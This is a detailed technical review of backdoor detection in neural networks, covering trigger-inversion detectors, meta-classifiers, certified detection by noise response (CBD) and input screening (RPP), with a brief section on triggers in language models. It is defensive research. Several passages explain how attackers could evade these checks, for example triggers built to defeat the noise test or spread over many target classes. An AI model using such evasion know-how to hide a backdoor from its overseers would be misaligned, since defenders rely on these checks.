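Neural Cleanse fails on triggers of 10×10 and larger on both datasets. K-Arm fails from 13×13 on the digits and from 18×18 on CIFAR-10. CatchBackdoor stays above the 50% threshold at every trigger size, but on the digits it is only six points above it at the largest size. Jin and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse and another detector, ABS, drop below 50% once the trigger is larger than 13×13, but their table has no figures for ABS and shows Neural Cleanse already failing at 10×10.

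Each percentage is the share of a model's reconstructed images that went to one class. They don't measure how many backdoored models a defender would catch. The figures for Neural Cleanse are oddly low, since its search normally continues until 99% of images reach the chosen class. Jin and colleagues may have run it differently or applied its triggers to new images.

Rah and Cho (2025), in *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, found that Neural Cleanse failed at even smaller trigger sizes on handwritten digits. They poisoned 3% of the training data by stamping a white square on nines and relabelling them as zeros, and ran 50 tests for each square size. Neural Cleanse detected between 94% and 98% of the backdoors with squares from 1×1 to 4×4. It detected none with 8×8 or 16×16 squares. Their printed scoring formula omits the constant 1.4826, but this omission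 cannot explain the misses because it would make the test flag more classes.

Rah and Cho's own method detected 94% to 98% at every trigger size. It starts from a triggered image and measures how much the image must change to get each of the other labels. A nine with a white square still looks like a nine, so an unusually small change is enough to make the network classify it as a nine. Someone with only the model can't use this method because they don't have a triggered image. Rah and Cho don't give a false positive rate.

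For handwritten digits, the measured limit of Neural Cleanse is a trigger covering 18% of the image in the original study, between 6% and 13% in Jin and colleagues' comparison, and between 2% and 8% in Rah and Cho's. The studies used different networks, shares of poisoned images and detection criteria, so they don't establish a single limit. The two lower figures come from researchers promoting a rival method. But Wang, Yao and colleagues, who had no such motive, also found that detection fails as the trigger grows.

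### Cutting the cost of the search

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every class. On the face network with 1,283 classes, each search took 14.6 seconds and the whole test took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early, then finishing only those for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes.

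Stopping early can discard the target class, because its mask sometimes starts large and shrinks only later. Reconstruction also takes far more computation if the trigger works only on images from one class, because the defender must then try every pair of source and target classes. A network with 1,000 classes has 999,000 such pairs.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, treat this as a gambling problem. A gambler facing many slot machines must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In K-Arm, each machine, or arm, is one possible target class or one pair of classes:

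1. Rank the classes by the scores that the network gives them on clean images, and drop those that rarely come near the top. On networks with 1,000 classes, this left about 20.
2. Run two short rounds of trigger inversion for each remaining arm.
3. In each later round, work on the arm whose mask is smallest or has been shrinking fastest. With a probability of 30%, pick an arm at random instead.
4. Stop when the time runs out or one mask is small enough, and flag the model if the smallest mask is below a fixed size.

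K-Arm also deals with a common kind of false alarm. When two classes look alike, a small natural feature, such as a dog's nose pasted onto a cat, can turn one into the other in a network without a backdoor. The masks needed to change A to B and B to A are then similar in size, whereas a backdoor from A to B usually makes that change much easier than the reverse. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and favours pairs in which one direction is far easier.

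Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on models from TrojAI, a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In three rounds of the competition, checking both directions raised K-Arm's average accuracy from 78% to 89%, with an average run time of 278 seconds per model. Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model in each round.

The competition also has test models that only the organisers know to be clean or backdoored, which makes the comparison fairer than one using models the researchers prepared. K-Arm had an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, and guessing scores 0.5. Neural Cleanse ran out of time in every round.

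K-Arm runs fewer searches but still relies on the trigger being small. It still penalizes mask size and applies a limit on that size as its final test, and Shen and colleagues place large triggers outside its scope. Its failures in the sweep by Jin and colleagues are therefore to be expected.

Triggers with no fixed pattern cause a related problem. Wang, Mei and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing inversion methods fail on changes of image style because they search for a static pattern in the pixels. Even a mask that covers the whole image cannot represent a trigger that makes pictures look like old photographs, because that trigger changes each picture differently.

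### Detectors that do not need a small trigger

Some detectors avoid measuring the trigger altogether. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, look at the raw scores that a network gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. For each class c, they search for the input with the largest margin:

maximum over x of [score of c on x − highest score of any other class on x]

The search starts from several random inputs and keeps the largest margin it finds. It needs no clean images, and the resulting input need not resemble a real image. A network trained on poisoned data learns to score the target class highly whenever the trigger is present, regardless of the rest of the image. The target class therefore tends to have an unusually large maximum margin, which an outlier test on the margins can flag.

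This calculation doesn't depend on the trigger's area or shape, so the same test applies to a patch, a blended pattern or a warp. It also works if the trigger affects only some source classes. MM-BD needs a backdoor with a high attack success rate, and an unusual margin doesn't prove that a backdoor exists, so the method is heuristic. An attacker who controls training and knows about the test could try to keep the target class's margin normal. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tried such an attack and found that it required a slow optimisation in which one search runs inside another.

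Meta-classifiers learn from examples to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. In MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), the defender trains many small shadow models, some on clean data and some with backdoors, and records their outputs on a set of query inputs. The defender then trains a second network to classify models as clean or backdoored from these outputs, and applies it to the suspect model's outputs on the same queries.

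This approach has no built-in limit on trigger size, but the defender has to choose which triggers to plant in the shadow models. Wang, Xiang and colleagues point out that the detector may fail on a kind of trigger the defender did not plant. Training the shadow models also takes a lot of computing and a relatively large number of clean images.

Shen and colleagues tested a similar method, ULP, which learns its queries from a pool of clean and backdoored models. They trained it on 500 TrojAI models and ran it on the competition's hidden models. It took a tenth of a second per model, but its AUC was only 0.59, not far above guessing. They suspect that ULP learned details of the training models and that the competition's triggers had little in common.

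Other tests, such as Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), examine the network's neurons. ABS raises the activation of one neuron at a time while the network classifies clean images. If the network then assigns many kinds of images to the same class, the neuron may be part of a backdoor. ABS then searches for a trigger that strongly activates the most suspicious neurons, and flags the model if that trigger works.

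ABS depends on picking the right neurons. In one TrojAI model, the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked only 134th, so a search based on the top ten missed it. The accuracy of ABS also varies a good deal with the kind of model. Shen and colleagues measured an average of about 69% on the training models from the four competition rounds, but ABS correctly classified all 14 networks with 1,000 classes and patch triggers.

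CatchBackdoor follows chains of neurons instead of single neurons. It starts from a clean image or random noise, finds the neurons in each layer that most influence the answer, and repeatedly adjusts the input to strengthen that influence. In backdoored networks, different starting points tend to lead to the same chain. CatchBackdoor then uses that chain to compute a change to the input, without penalizing the size of the change.

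Jin and colleagues also tested an attack called adversarial backdoor embedding, which they class among those that tend to change every pixel. CatchBackdoor detected it on all seven networks, with label change rates from 75% to 91%, while Neural Cleanse and ABS detected it on none.

Class scores on clean images can reveal a backdoor. If poisoned training images show cats but carry the target label, for example, the network learns to connect ordinary cat features with the target class. On clean images of cats, the target class's score is then often unusually close to the highest. K-Arm uses this only to decide which classes to search, but Shen and colleagues also tried it as a detector of input-specific triggers. It identified all the backdoored models, four on each of two datasets, with no false alarms.

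An attacker can suppress this signal during training, but this makes the model less accurate. In the test by Shen and colleagues, K-Arm's accuracy in detecting backdoors fell from 100% to 40%, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 80% to 65.5%.

### Reading a reconstructed trigger

A reconstructed trigger may differ from the one the attacker planted. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared the two and found that, for their white squares, the reconstructions were in the right place and roughly the right shape. On traffic signs, for example, the reconstructed mask had a size of 14.7, while the planted square had a size of 16.

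Two of the face networks were backdoored with another attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. The reconstructed triggers differed from the planted ones in appearance and position, and their masks were 311 and 574 instead of about 3,500. They still made the networks classify at least 97.5% of images as the target class.

The difference matters for repair. In one of these networks, the researchers used the reconstructed trigger to find the neurons responsible for the backdoor and switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted one still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger cut the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

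Abad and colleagues offer an explanation for such alternative triggers. They define the direction of the backdoor as the difference between the network's average internal features on triggered images and on clean images. In one network, they moved the features of clean images along this direction without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Any change to an image that moves its features far enough in this direction should therefore activate the backdoor, whatever the change looks like.

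After one method of repairing the networks, the planted triggers worked on 9% to 21% of images and the alternative triggers on 74% to 87%. After another method, the planted triggers worked on 8% to 10% and the alternatives on 63% to 85%. The rates for the alternatives are lower than the 90% in the paper's summary, but still far above chance.

Because the search tailors each change to one image, it may also succeed on clean networks. Abad and colleagues checked that the planted triggers have no effect on clean networks, but they do not report running their search on one, so it is hard to tell how much of its success after repair comes from the backdoor. The reconstructions by Wang, Yao and colleagues are better evidence that alternative triggers exist, because each is a single pattern that works on nearly all images, and the clean version of the network had no unusually small pattern that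 did this.

Alternative triggers can also help the defender. One of the two face networks had a trigger covering 7% of the image, but a mask covering about 0.6% was enough to reveal the backdoor. The sweeps with large white squares show that a defender cannot rely on finding such a small substitute.

A small reconstructed trigger is good evidence that something is wrong with a class, especially if the reverse change needs a much larger mask, but it does not reliably show what the attacker's trigger looks like or how large it is. Filtering incoming images for the reconstructed pattern could therefore miss the real trigger, and a repair that stops the pattern from working may leave the backdoor in place.

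After a repair, the defender should run the whole search again. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class, and a single run found and removed only one of them. Three rounds of searching and retraining brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. If a search of the repaired model finds nothing, that is evidence only against triggers the search could have found, which are mostly small.

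### Triggers in language models

In language models, the size of a trigger is the number of tokens it contains, a token being a word or part of a word. Short triggers are again easier to reconstruct, but the difficulty grows much faster with size than it does for images. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a defender can try every one-token trigger, but there are 2.5 billion possible triggers of two tokens and 125 trillion of three. The defender also cannot shrink a trigger gradually, as with an image mask, because tokens are discrete, and the result of a smooth search has to be converted back into real tokens. The outlier test no longer works as it does for image classifiers, because it compares mask sizes across a fixed list of classes and a language model can produce any text. The defender must first guess what the attacker wants the model to write.

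## Detecting a backdoored model with a guarantee

If a certified detector raises no alarm, the model contains none of the attacks that the detector's theorem covers, whereas a search that finds no trigger doesn't prove that none exists. *On the Limitation of Backdoor Detection Methods* (Pichler, 2023) proves that universal backdoor detection is impossible unless the inputs can take only very few values, so no theorem can cover every attack without conditions.

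CBD, a detector by Xiang and colleagues, guarantees detection only if the trigger is small in magnitude and robust to random noise. The defender measures how the suspect model responds to noise and compares this with the responses of clean models trained for the comparison.

### Measuring the response to noise

To test a model with K classes, the defender takes these steps:

1. Choose one clean image from each class that the model classifies correctly.
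2. Make 1,024 copies of each image and add fresh noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Classify all the copies, and record for each image what share of its copies went to each class.
4. Average these shares over the K images and take the largest one.

Xiang and colleagues call this number the local dominant probability (LDP). In a clean model with four classes and light noise, most copies keep the class of the original image, so each class gets about a quarter of the copies and the LDP is about 0.25. Suppose a backdoored model instead assigns the target class to 60% of the copies of three images and to all the copies of the fourth, which actually belongs to that class. The target class's average share is then 0.7, and so is the LDP.

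A backdoor can have this effect because, if its trigger still works under noise, the model also assigns inputs near the triggered image to the target class. When the trigger is small, the clean image is close to its triggered version, so many noisy copies of the clean image fall among those inputs. CBD also predicts that the class with the largest share is the target class, and Xiang and colleagues count a detection only if this prediction is correct.

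The result depends on the noise level σ. With too little noise, every copy keeps its original class and the LDP is close to 1/K, whether or not the model has a backdoor. With too much noise, even a clean model may put nearly all the copies in one class. Xiang and colleagues raise σ until their clean shadow models assign less than 10% of the copies to the original image's class. This gave σ = 1.15 for traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), 0.39 for house numbers (SVHN) and 1.14 for CIFAR-10.

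Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.14 often changes a value by more than the difference between black and white. A model that guessed among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would also get 10% right. At this noise level, the shadow models can no longer recognise the pictures.

### Comparing the model with clean ones

CBD uses conformal prediction to set the threshold above which an LDP counts as suspicious. Conformal prediction ranks a new value against a set of reference values and doesn't assume a particular distribution. Here the reference values are the LDPs of shadow models, which have the same architecture as the suspect model and which the defender trains on clean images.

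Suppose there are 100 shadow models. If the suspect model is clean and its LDP comes from the same distribution as theirs, its LDP is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 values. At the usual significance level of 5%, CBD raises an alarm when the suspect model's LDP exceeds at least 95 of the shadow models' values. A clean model causes a false alarm when its LDP is among the six highest of the 101, which has a probability of 6/101, or 5.9%.

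*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard formula, which is slightly stricter because it counts the new value as one of those at least as extreme as itself. The suspect model would then have to exceed 96 reference values, and the probability of a false alarm would be 5/101, just under 5%.

Shadow models have little training data, and a few of them have very high LDPs, which raise the threshold and make the detector miss attacks. CBD therefore lets the defender discard the m largest reference values as outliers. With 20 of 100 discarded, the threshold falls from the 95th smallest value to the 76th smallest.

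Poisoning also gives the target class extra training images, which might raise the LDP even without a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues checked this with two groups of 20 clean SVHN models. One group had 3,000 training images per class, and the other had 4,400 additional images in one class. The mean LDPs were 0.445 and 0.429, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so uneven classes don't seem to explain the high LDPs in backdoored models.

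### The detection theorem

CBD must flag an attack if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) + Φ⁻¹(π))

The symbols have these meanings:

- Δ is the trigger's perturbation magnitude, taking the largest value over the K images used in the test.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- s is the alarm threshold, which is the reference value that the suspect model's LDP must exceed.
- π is the trigger's robustness. For each of the K images, add the trigger and then the noise, and find the probability that the model chooses the target class. The lowest of these K probabilities is π.
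- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

At the CIFAR-10 noise level of σ = 1.14, and assuming a threshold of s = 0.5 and a robustness of π = 0.99, the limit is 1.14 × (0 + 2.33) = 2.65. The 3×3 patch with a shift of 0.5 per value has a magnitude of 2.6, just inside the limit, while the 10×10 patch has a magnitude of 8.7, far outside it.

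This comparison is valid only if the limit and the magnitudes use the same pixel scale. The paper's appendix gives the test triggers in fractions of 255, which implies pixel values from 0 to 1. The traffic-sign triggers change about a quarter of the 1,024 pixels, each in three colours, by random amounts between 0 and 12/255. This gives a typical magnitude of 0.75, which matches the stated maximum for that test.

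The limit is sensitive to both s and π, as the next table shows for σ = 1.14.

| Robustness π | Limit at s = 0.3 | Limit at s = 0.5 | Limit at s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 2.06 | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 2.47 | 1.88 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 3.25 | 2.65 | 2.05 |
| 0.999 | 4.12 | 3.52 | 2.92 |

If 10% of the noisy triggered copies miss the target class instead of 1%, the guarantee no longer covers the 3×3 patch at any of these thresholds. It would cover the 10×10 patch at s = 0.5 only if the trigger failed less than once in 80 trillion noisy copies.

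### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses a result from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which bounds how much a classifier's answers can change when noisy copies of an image are all shifted by the same amount. Because the noise is random, the same noisy image can arise with or without the shift, and the classifier gives it the same answer either way.

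CBD's theorem follows in four steps:

1. With the trigger and the noise, each of the K images goes to the target class with a probability of at least π.
2. Removing the trigger shifts the noisy copies by at most Δ. In the worst case, the classifier divides the inputs along a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The probability of the target class then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ), and no classifier can make it fall further.
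3. This lower limit applies to every one of the K images, so it also applies to their average. The LDP is the largest average share of any class, so it is at least as high.
4. If the lower limit is above s, the LDP is too, and CBD raises an alarm. Solving for Δ gives the condition in the theorem.

Step 2 does not depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker controlled the training or edited the weights by hand. The guarantee also does not require the shadow models to resemble the suspect model, since they only supply the threshold.

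But step 2 also means that, when the trigger is faint and the noise is heavy, the theorem covers only models that send almost all images that noisy to the target class, with or without the trigger. For a trigger of magnitude 0.75 with π = 0.99 and σ = 1.14, the lower limit is Φ(2.33 − 0.66), or about 0.95, so at least 95% of the noisy copies of clean images must also go to the target class.

An attacker doesn't need a trigger that robust to noise. In their talk slides, Xiang and colleagues argue that a trigger that is not robust to noise will fail in practice. Ordinary camera noise or image compression could disable a fragile trigger, but these disturbances are far weaker than noise with a standard deviation of 1.14. An attacker who controls training could include heavily noisy triggered images with random labels, so that the trigger works on ordinary pictures while π stays low. The theorem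 would then give no guarantee, and the LDP might look normal. The paper's experiments don't include such an attack.

### The limit on false alarms

The 5.9% chance of a false alarm is an average over all the sets of shadow models that a defender might train. Bates and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weak for a defender who has only one set, because an unlucky set can give too many false alarms every time it is used.

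Xiang and colleagues therefore prove a bound that also describes the spread. With N shadow models, m discarded values and a significance level of α, let l be α(N − m + 1) rounded down. The false positive rate for a given set of shadow models then tends to be no higher than a random variable with a Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has mean (m + l + 1)/(N + 1). The table below gives the mean and the 95th percentile at α = 5%.

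| Shadow models | Values discarded | Mean of the bound | 95th percentile of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 14.9% | 21% |
| 100 | 20 | 24.8% | 32% |
| 100 | 40 | 43.6% | 52% |
| 10 | 2 | 27.3% | 51% |

Discarding 20 values to catch more attacks raises the average permitted rate from about 6% to about 25%. If the actual rate came close to 25%, a defender who screens many downloaded models, most of them clean, would find it hard to accept.

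In practice, the false positive rate is often much lower than the bound, because the bound treats clean suspect models as if they were shadow models, and models with more training data tend to have lower LDPs. The proof assumes this tendency, and the bound would not hold without it. Histograms of the LDPs on all four datasets support the assumption, but a defender has no clean, fully trained models to check it on for a new task.

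Xiang and colleagues also tested the bound. They trained 300 shadow models on traffic signs, drew 25, 50 or 100 of them as the reference set, and measured the false positive rate on the rest, repeating this 500 times for each setting. The rates stayed within the predicted distribution, and their upper end fell as the reference set grew.

### Tests with faint random triggers

The main test of the guarantee used 50 backdoored models per dataset, each with its own random trigger of magnitude up to 0.75. The fourth dataset, TinyImageNet, has 200 classes and slightly larger images (64 by 64 pixels). Because random patterns are hard for a network to learn, the attackers poisoned 7.8% to 15.3% of the training data. Xiang and colleagues then repeated the test with magnitudes from 0.75 to 1.5. Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate, followed by the certified true positive rate in brackets.

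| Dataset | Magnitude up to 0.75 | Magnitude from 0.75 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% (98%) | 100% (68%) |
| SVHN | 100% (84%) | 100% (76%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% (98%) | 100% (100%) |
| TinyImageNet | 72% (40%) | 84% (28%) |

For the fainter triggers, the false positive rates were 0% on GTSRB and SVHN, 6% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on TinyImageNet. CBD flagged every attack that met the condition.

These are the best results over a range of noise levels and numbers of discarded values. A defender may do worse, because they have to choose both in advance, without backdoored models to test them on. The method for choosing the noise level σ from the shadow models gives values close to the ones that worked best. To decide how many reference values to discard, Xiang and colleagues suggest an outlier test, which would discard 16% on GTSRB and between 1% and 6% on the other datasets. But the best certified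 rates on GTSRB, SVHN and CIFAR-10 all came from discarding 20%.

The stronger triggers lowered the certified rate on three datasets but raised it slightly on CIFAR-10. A stronger trigger uses up more of the limit, but it can also be more robust. Xiang and colleagues suggest that ordinary image features interfere with the network's learning of a very faint trigger. The best measured detection rates did not fall on any dataset. At least for patterns of this kind, stronger triggers therefore reduce the detection CBD can guarantee more than the detection it achieves in practice.

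TinyImageNet has the lowest rates. Its clean models are only 47% accurate, and π is the minimum over 200 images instead of ten, so a single image on which the trigger is weak can remove the guarantee.

Xiang and colleagues accept that the guarantee weakens as triggers grow, but argue that other detectors, or a person looking at the images, would easily detect a large trigger. This is doubtful for many of the triggers the theorem doesn't cover. A trigger of magnitude 1.5 spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image shifts each value by only about seven of the 255 brightness steps. And someone who has only the model has no triggered images to look at.

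### Comparison with heuristic detectors

A second experiment compared CBD with two trigger inversion methods, Neural Cleanse and K-Arm, and with the meta-classifier MNTD. The triggers were a 2×2 patch of noise (3×3 on SVHN), a faint chessboard pattern and a blended pattern with a mixing rate of 0.1. There were 20 models for each combination of trigger and dataset, so each model accounts for five percentage points. The table shows the percentage of models that each detector flagged, with CBD's certified rate in brackets. For clean models, the percentage flagged is the false positive rate.

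| Models | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | MNTD | CBD, none discarded | CBD, 20 discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, clean | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GTSRB, patch | 50 | 100 | 20 | 75 (5) | 90 (15) |
| GTSRB, chessboard | 75 | 100 | 0 | 95 (80) | 95 (85) |
| GTSRB, blended | 20 | 100 | 0 | 80 (20) | 95 (35) |
| SVHN, clean | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN, patch | 80 | 100 | 10 | 75 (45) | 95 (65) |
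| SVHN, chessboard | 100 | 70 | 10 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| SVHN, blended | 95 | 40 | 15 | 80 (75) | 90 (80) |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 35 | 100 | 90 | 50 (5) | 75 (25) |
| CIFAR-10, chessboard | 95 | 80 | 100 | 100 (90) | 100 (100) |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 60 | 55 | 75 | 45 (30) | 60 (40) |

K-Arm caught all 60 models with a patch. With no values discarded, CBD caught 40 of them but certified only 11. Discarding 20 values raised those counts to 52 and 21. On traffic signs, CBD detected 75% to 90% of the patches and certified 5% to 15%. CBD did better than K-Arm on the chessboard, catching 59 of 60 models and certifying 54 without discarding any values, while K-Arm caught 50.

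Xiang and colleagues set the thresholds for K-Arm and MNTD using models they knew to be clean or backdoored, an advantage that a real defender lacks. For each detector, they chose the threshold that caught the most attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. With a threshold chosen in the same way, the LDP caught 89.4% of the attacks on average, compared with 82.8% for K-Arm and 35.6% for MNTD. But on CIFAR-10 it caught only 65% of the patch attacks, while K-Arm caught them all.

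CBD with 20 values discarded had a similar average, 88.9%, but it flagged a quarter of the clean models on CIFAR-10, which is about equal to the false-alarm bound. With no values discarded, its average was 77.2% and it raised no false alarms on any dataset.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the low certified rates for patches to the large magnitudes of those triggers, and their slides list the gap between detected and certified patches as a limitation. The worked example above is also optimistic. A 2×2 patch with a shift of 0.5 has a magnitude of about 1.7, so at σ = 1.14 and s = 0.5 it needs a robustness of only 0.93. Yet on CIFAR-10, with nothing discarded, only one patch in 20 qualified. Either these patches had a robustness below 0.93 or the threshold was well above 0.5.

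### Estimating the robustness

The theorem uses exact probabilities, but an experimenter can only estimate them. Xiang and colleagues estimate π for each image as the plain share of 1,024 noisy triggered copies that reach the target class. If all 1,024 copies of every image reach it, every estimate is 1, and the limit on the trigger's magnitude is infinite because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite.

This may have inflated the certified rates for the 3×3 patches on SVHN, where σ is 0.39. If one copy of 1,024 misses the target class, the limit cannot exceed 1.7, however low the threshold is. A patch with a shift of 0.5 per value has a magnitude of 2.6, yet CBD certified 45% of these patches with nothing discarded and 65% with 20 values discarded. Some of them may have been fainter than that, but the others could have met the condition only if the estimate was exactly 1.

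Certificates against adversarial examples use a more cautious procedure. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes how Cohen and colleagues draw 100,000 noisy copies and replace the observed share with a lower confidence bound, which leaves a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. At the same confidence level, the lower bound on the probability after 1,024 hits out of 1,024 is only 0.993. With this bound and a threshold of 0.5, the limit on SVHN would be just under 1, and most bold 3×3 patches would lose their certificate.

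Using plain shares affects how far the certified rate can be trusted, but not whether CBD raises an alarm, because the test does not use π. The problem is smaller for the faint random triggers on CIFAR-10, because a magnitude of 0.75 at σ = 1.14 requires a robustness of only about 0.75 if the threshold is 0.5.

### Images, shadow models and computing time

Most of the computing time goes into training the shadow models. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, training one took 31 to 45 seconds on the three smaller datasets and 41 minutes on TinyImageNet. Measuring a model's LDP took 4 to 8 seconds, or 86 seconds on TinyImageNet. Testing a first model therefore takes a little over an hour with 100 shadow models on CIFAR-10, and about 35 hours with 50 shadow models on TinyImageNet.

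Checking later models for the same task takes much less computation, because the defender can reuse the reference values and only has to measure one new LDP. A different architecture would probably require a new set of shadow models, since these share the architecture of the suspect model. By comparison, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes, and that BARBIE, a recent heuristic detector, needs more than five hours for one with 200.

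A defender can also train ten shadow models instead of 100, which reduces the time on CIFAR-10 to between six and seven minutes. With a fifth of the values discarded in both cases, the detection rates hardly changed for most triggers. The largest drop was for the SVHN patches, where the detection rate fell from 95% to 75% and the certified rate from 65% to 45%. But with ten shadow models, the 95th percentile of the false-alarm bound is 51%, which makes the bound almost useless.

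The number of clean images matters more. In the faint-trigger test on CIFAR-10, the defender had 5,000 clean images, a quarter as many as the 20,000 used to train each suspect model. With only 100 images per class for the shadow models and 20 values discarded, CBD detected 35% of CIFAR-10 patches, down from 75%, and certified none. Discarding 40 values raised detection to 60% and certification to 10%. The measured false positive rate was 5%, although the bound permits an average of 44%.

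### Warps, selective triggers and several backdoors

CBD misses WaNet's warped triggers because heavy noise destroys the details that the warp displaces. The robustness π is then low, so the theorem gives no guarantee, and the model does not assign the noisy copies to the target class unusually often.

The defender can also exploit this fragility by classifying many noisy copies of each input and taking the most common answer. Xiang and colleagues tested this with 1,024 copies per input, after training 20 models with working WaNet backdoors on each of GTSRB and SVHN. At low noise levels, the average attack success rate dropped quickly, with no clear loss of accuracy on clean images. The defence requires about a thousand times as much computation per classification. It protects a running model's answers but does not show whether the model has a backdoor.

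Xiang and colleagues hope that certified detection and certified protection will one day cover all attacks between them, so that any trigger is either robust enough to detect or weak enough to disable. There is still a gap, because the noise that disables a trigger has to be light enough for the model to recognise the picture, while the noise in CBD's test is much heavier. A trigger that survives light noise but not heavy noise could escape both. An attacker might produce one by adding light noise to the warped training images.

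Triggers that work only on some classes also fall outside the guarantee. The robustness π is the minimum over one image from every class, so if the trigger doesn't change how the model classifies pictures of cats, π is close to zero. CBD might still flag such a model.

Xiang and colleagues leave out attacks with several triggers or target classes, but their proof would still apply to any single trigger that meets the condition. If the threshold is 0.5 or higher, however, two triggers with different target classes cannot both meet it, because each would require the model to assign more than half of the noisy copies of clean images to its own target class. An attacker who spreads a backdoor over many target classes may therefore keep every class's average share low.

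### Certified detection since CBD

CBD still appears to be the only certified detector that judges a whole model. Later detectors for the same setting, where the defender has only the trained model, rely on measured results. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes two problems with these detectors. If the attacker poisons very little of the training data, the backdoor may work but leave a trace too weak to detect. A class with unusually distinctive features can also look suspicious in a clean model.

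CBD's shadow models should help with the second problem because they learn the same distinctive classes, which raises the threshold where necessary. They do not help with the first problem. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with less poisoning, many attacks failed to produce a working backdoor, and CBD detected most of those that worked. However, those attacks poisoned at least 2.3% of the data, and an attacker with an easier-to-learn trigger could poison less.

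More recent guarantees apply to individual examples. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses conformal prediction to check the image-caption pairs used to train multimodal models. It compares them with reference pairs that an earlier stage of the method judged to be poisoned, and it limits the probability of passing a poisoned pair as clean. This guarantee depends on the reference pairs being similar to the poisoned pairs still to be found. CBD's conformal test instead limits the probability of flagging a clean model. The guarantee of Lin and colleagues also applies to individual training images.

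## Flagging triggered inputs with a guarantee

A defender who checks each incoming image for a trigger can keep using a model even if no test has shown it to be free of backdoors, because the trigger must be in the image to activate the backdoor. A false alarm rejects only one image instead of the whole model. But the check has to run for as long as the model is in use, and it cannot show beforehand whether the model has a backdoor.

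STRIP and similar input checks have no proven guarantee. RPP, by Lin and colleagues, has a proof meant to guarantee that it detects triggers above a certain magnitude. Other researchers have proved a limit on false alarms, or proved that covering parts of an image exposes any patch up to a chosen size.

### How RPP scores an image

RPP (Randomized Probability Perturbation) screens training images. A strong trigger should keep forcing the target class when the defender adds noise, so the model's class probabilities should hardly change. On an ordinary image they should change a lot. The defender takes these steps:

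1. Train a preliminary model on the suspect data until it has learned any backdoor.
2. Record the probability that this model gives to each class for the image under test.
3. Add random noise to three copies of the image and record the probabilities again.
4. For each copy, take the largest change in any class's probability. The average of the three is the image's score.
5. Score 100 clean images in the same way. At a significance level of 5%, the sixth lowest score is the threshold.
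6. Flag every training image that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the model gives the target class a probability of 0.99 on a triggered image, and 0.97, 0.90 and 0.95 on the noisy copies. The changes are 0.02, 0.09 and 0.04, so the score, which is their average, is 0.05. On the house-number images, the threshold was around 0.5 when all classes were the same size, so RPP would flag this image. The threshold fell to about 0.001 when one class was 200 times as large as the others.

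The method needs only the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images. On an A100 GPU, training the preliminary model on CIFAR-10 took just under ten minutes and checking an image took 16 milliseconds, so screening 50,000 images takes about 23 minutes, including training.

### The certificate and its proof

Lin and colleagues state that RPP must flag an image if its trigger's perturbation magnitude Δ lies between two limits:

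σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)) ≤ Δ ≤ σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

The symbols σ and Φ⁻¹ mean the same as in CBD's theorem, and p is the probability of the target class on the triggered image without noise. The number q is an upper bound on the probability that a noisy copy of the clean image is classified as the target class. The number ζ is an upper bound on the triggered image's score, and Lin and colleagues set it to the alarm threshold. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, q = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, the limits are 1.26 and 3.61, so a 3×3 patch of magnitude 2.6 falls between them. With ζ at the alarm threshold of 0.001, the range shrinks to between 3.57 and 3.61.

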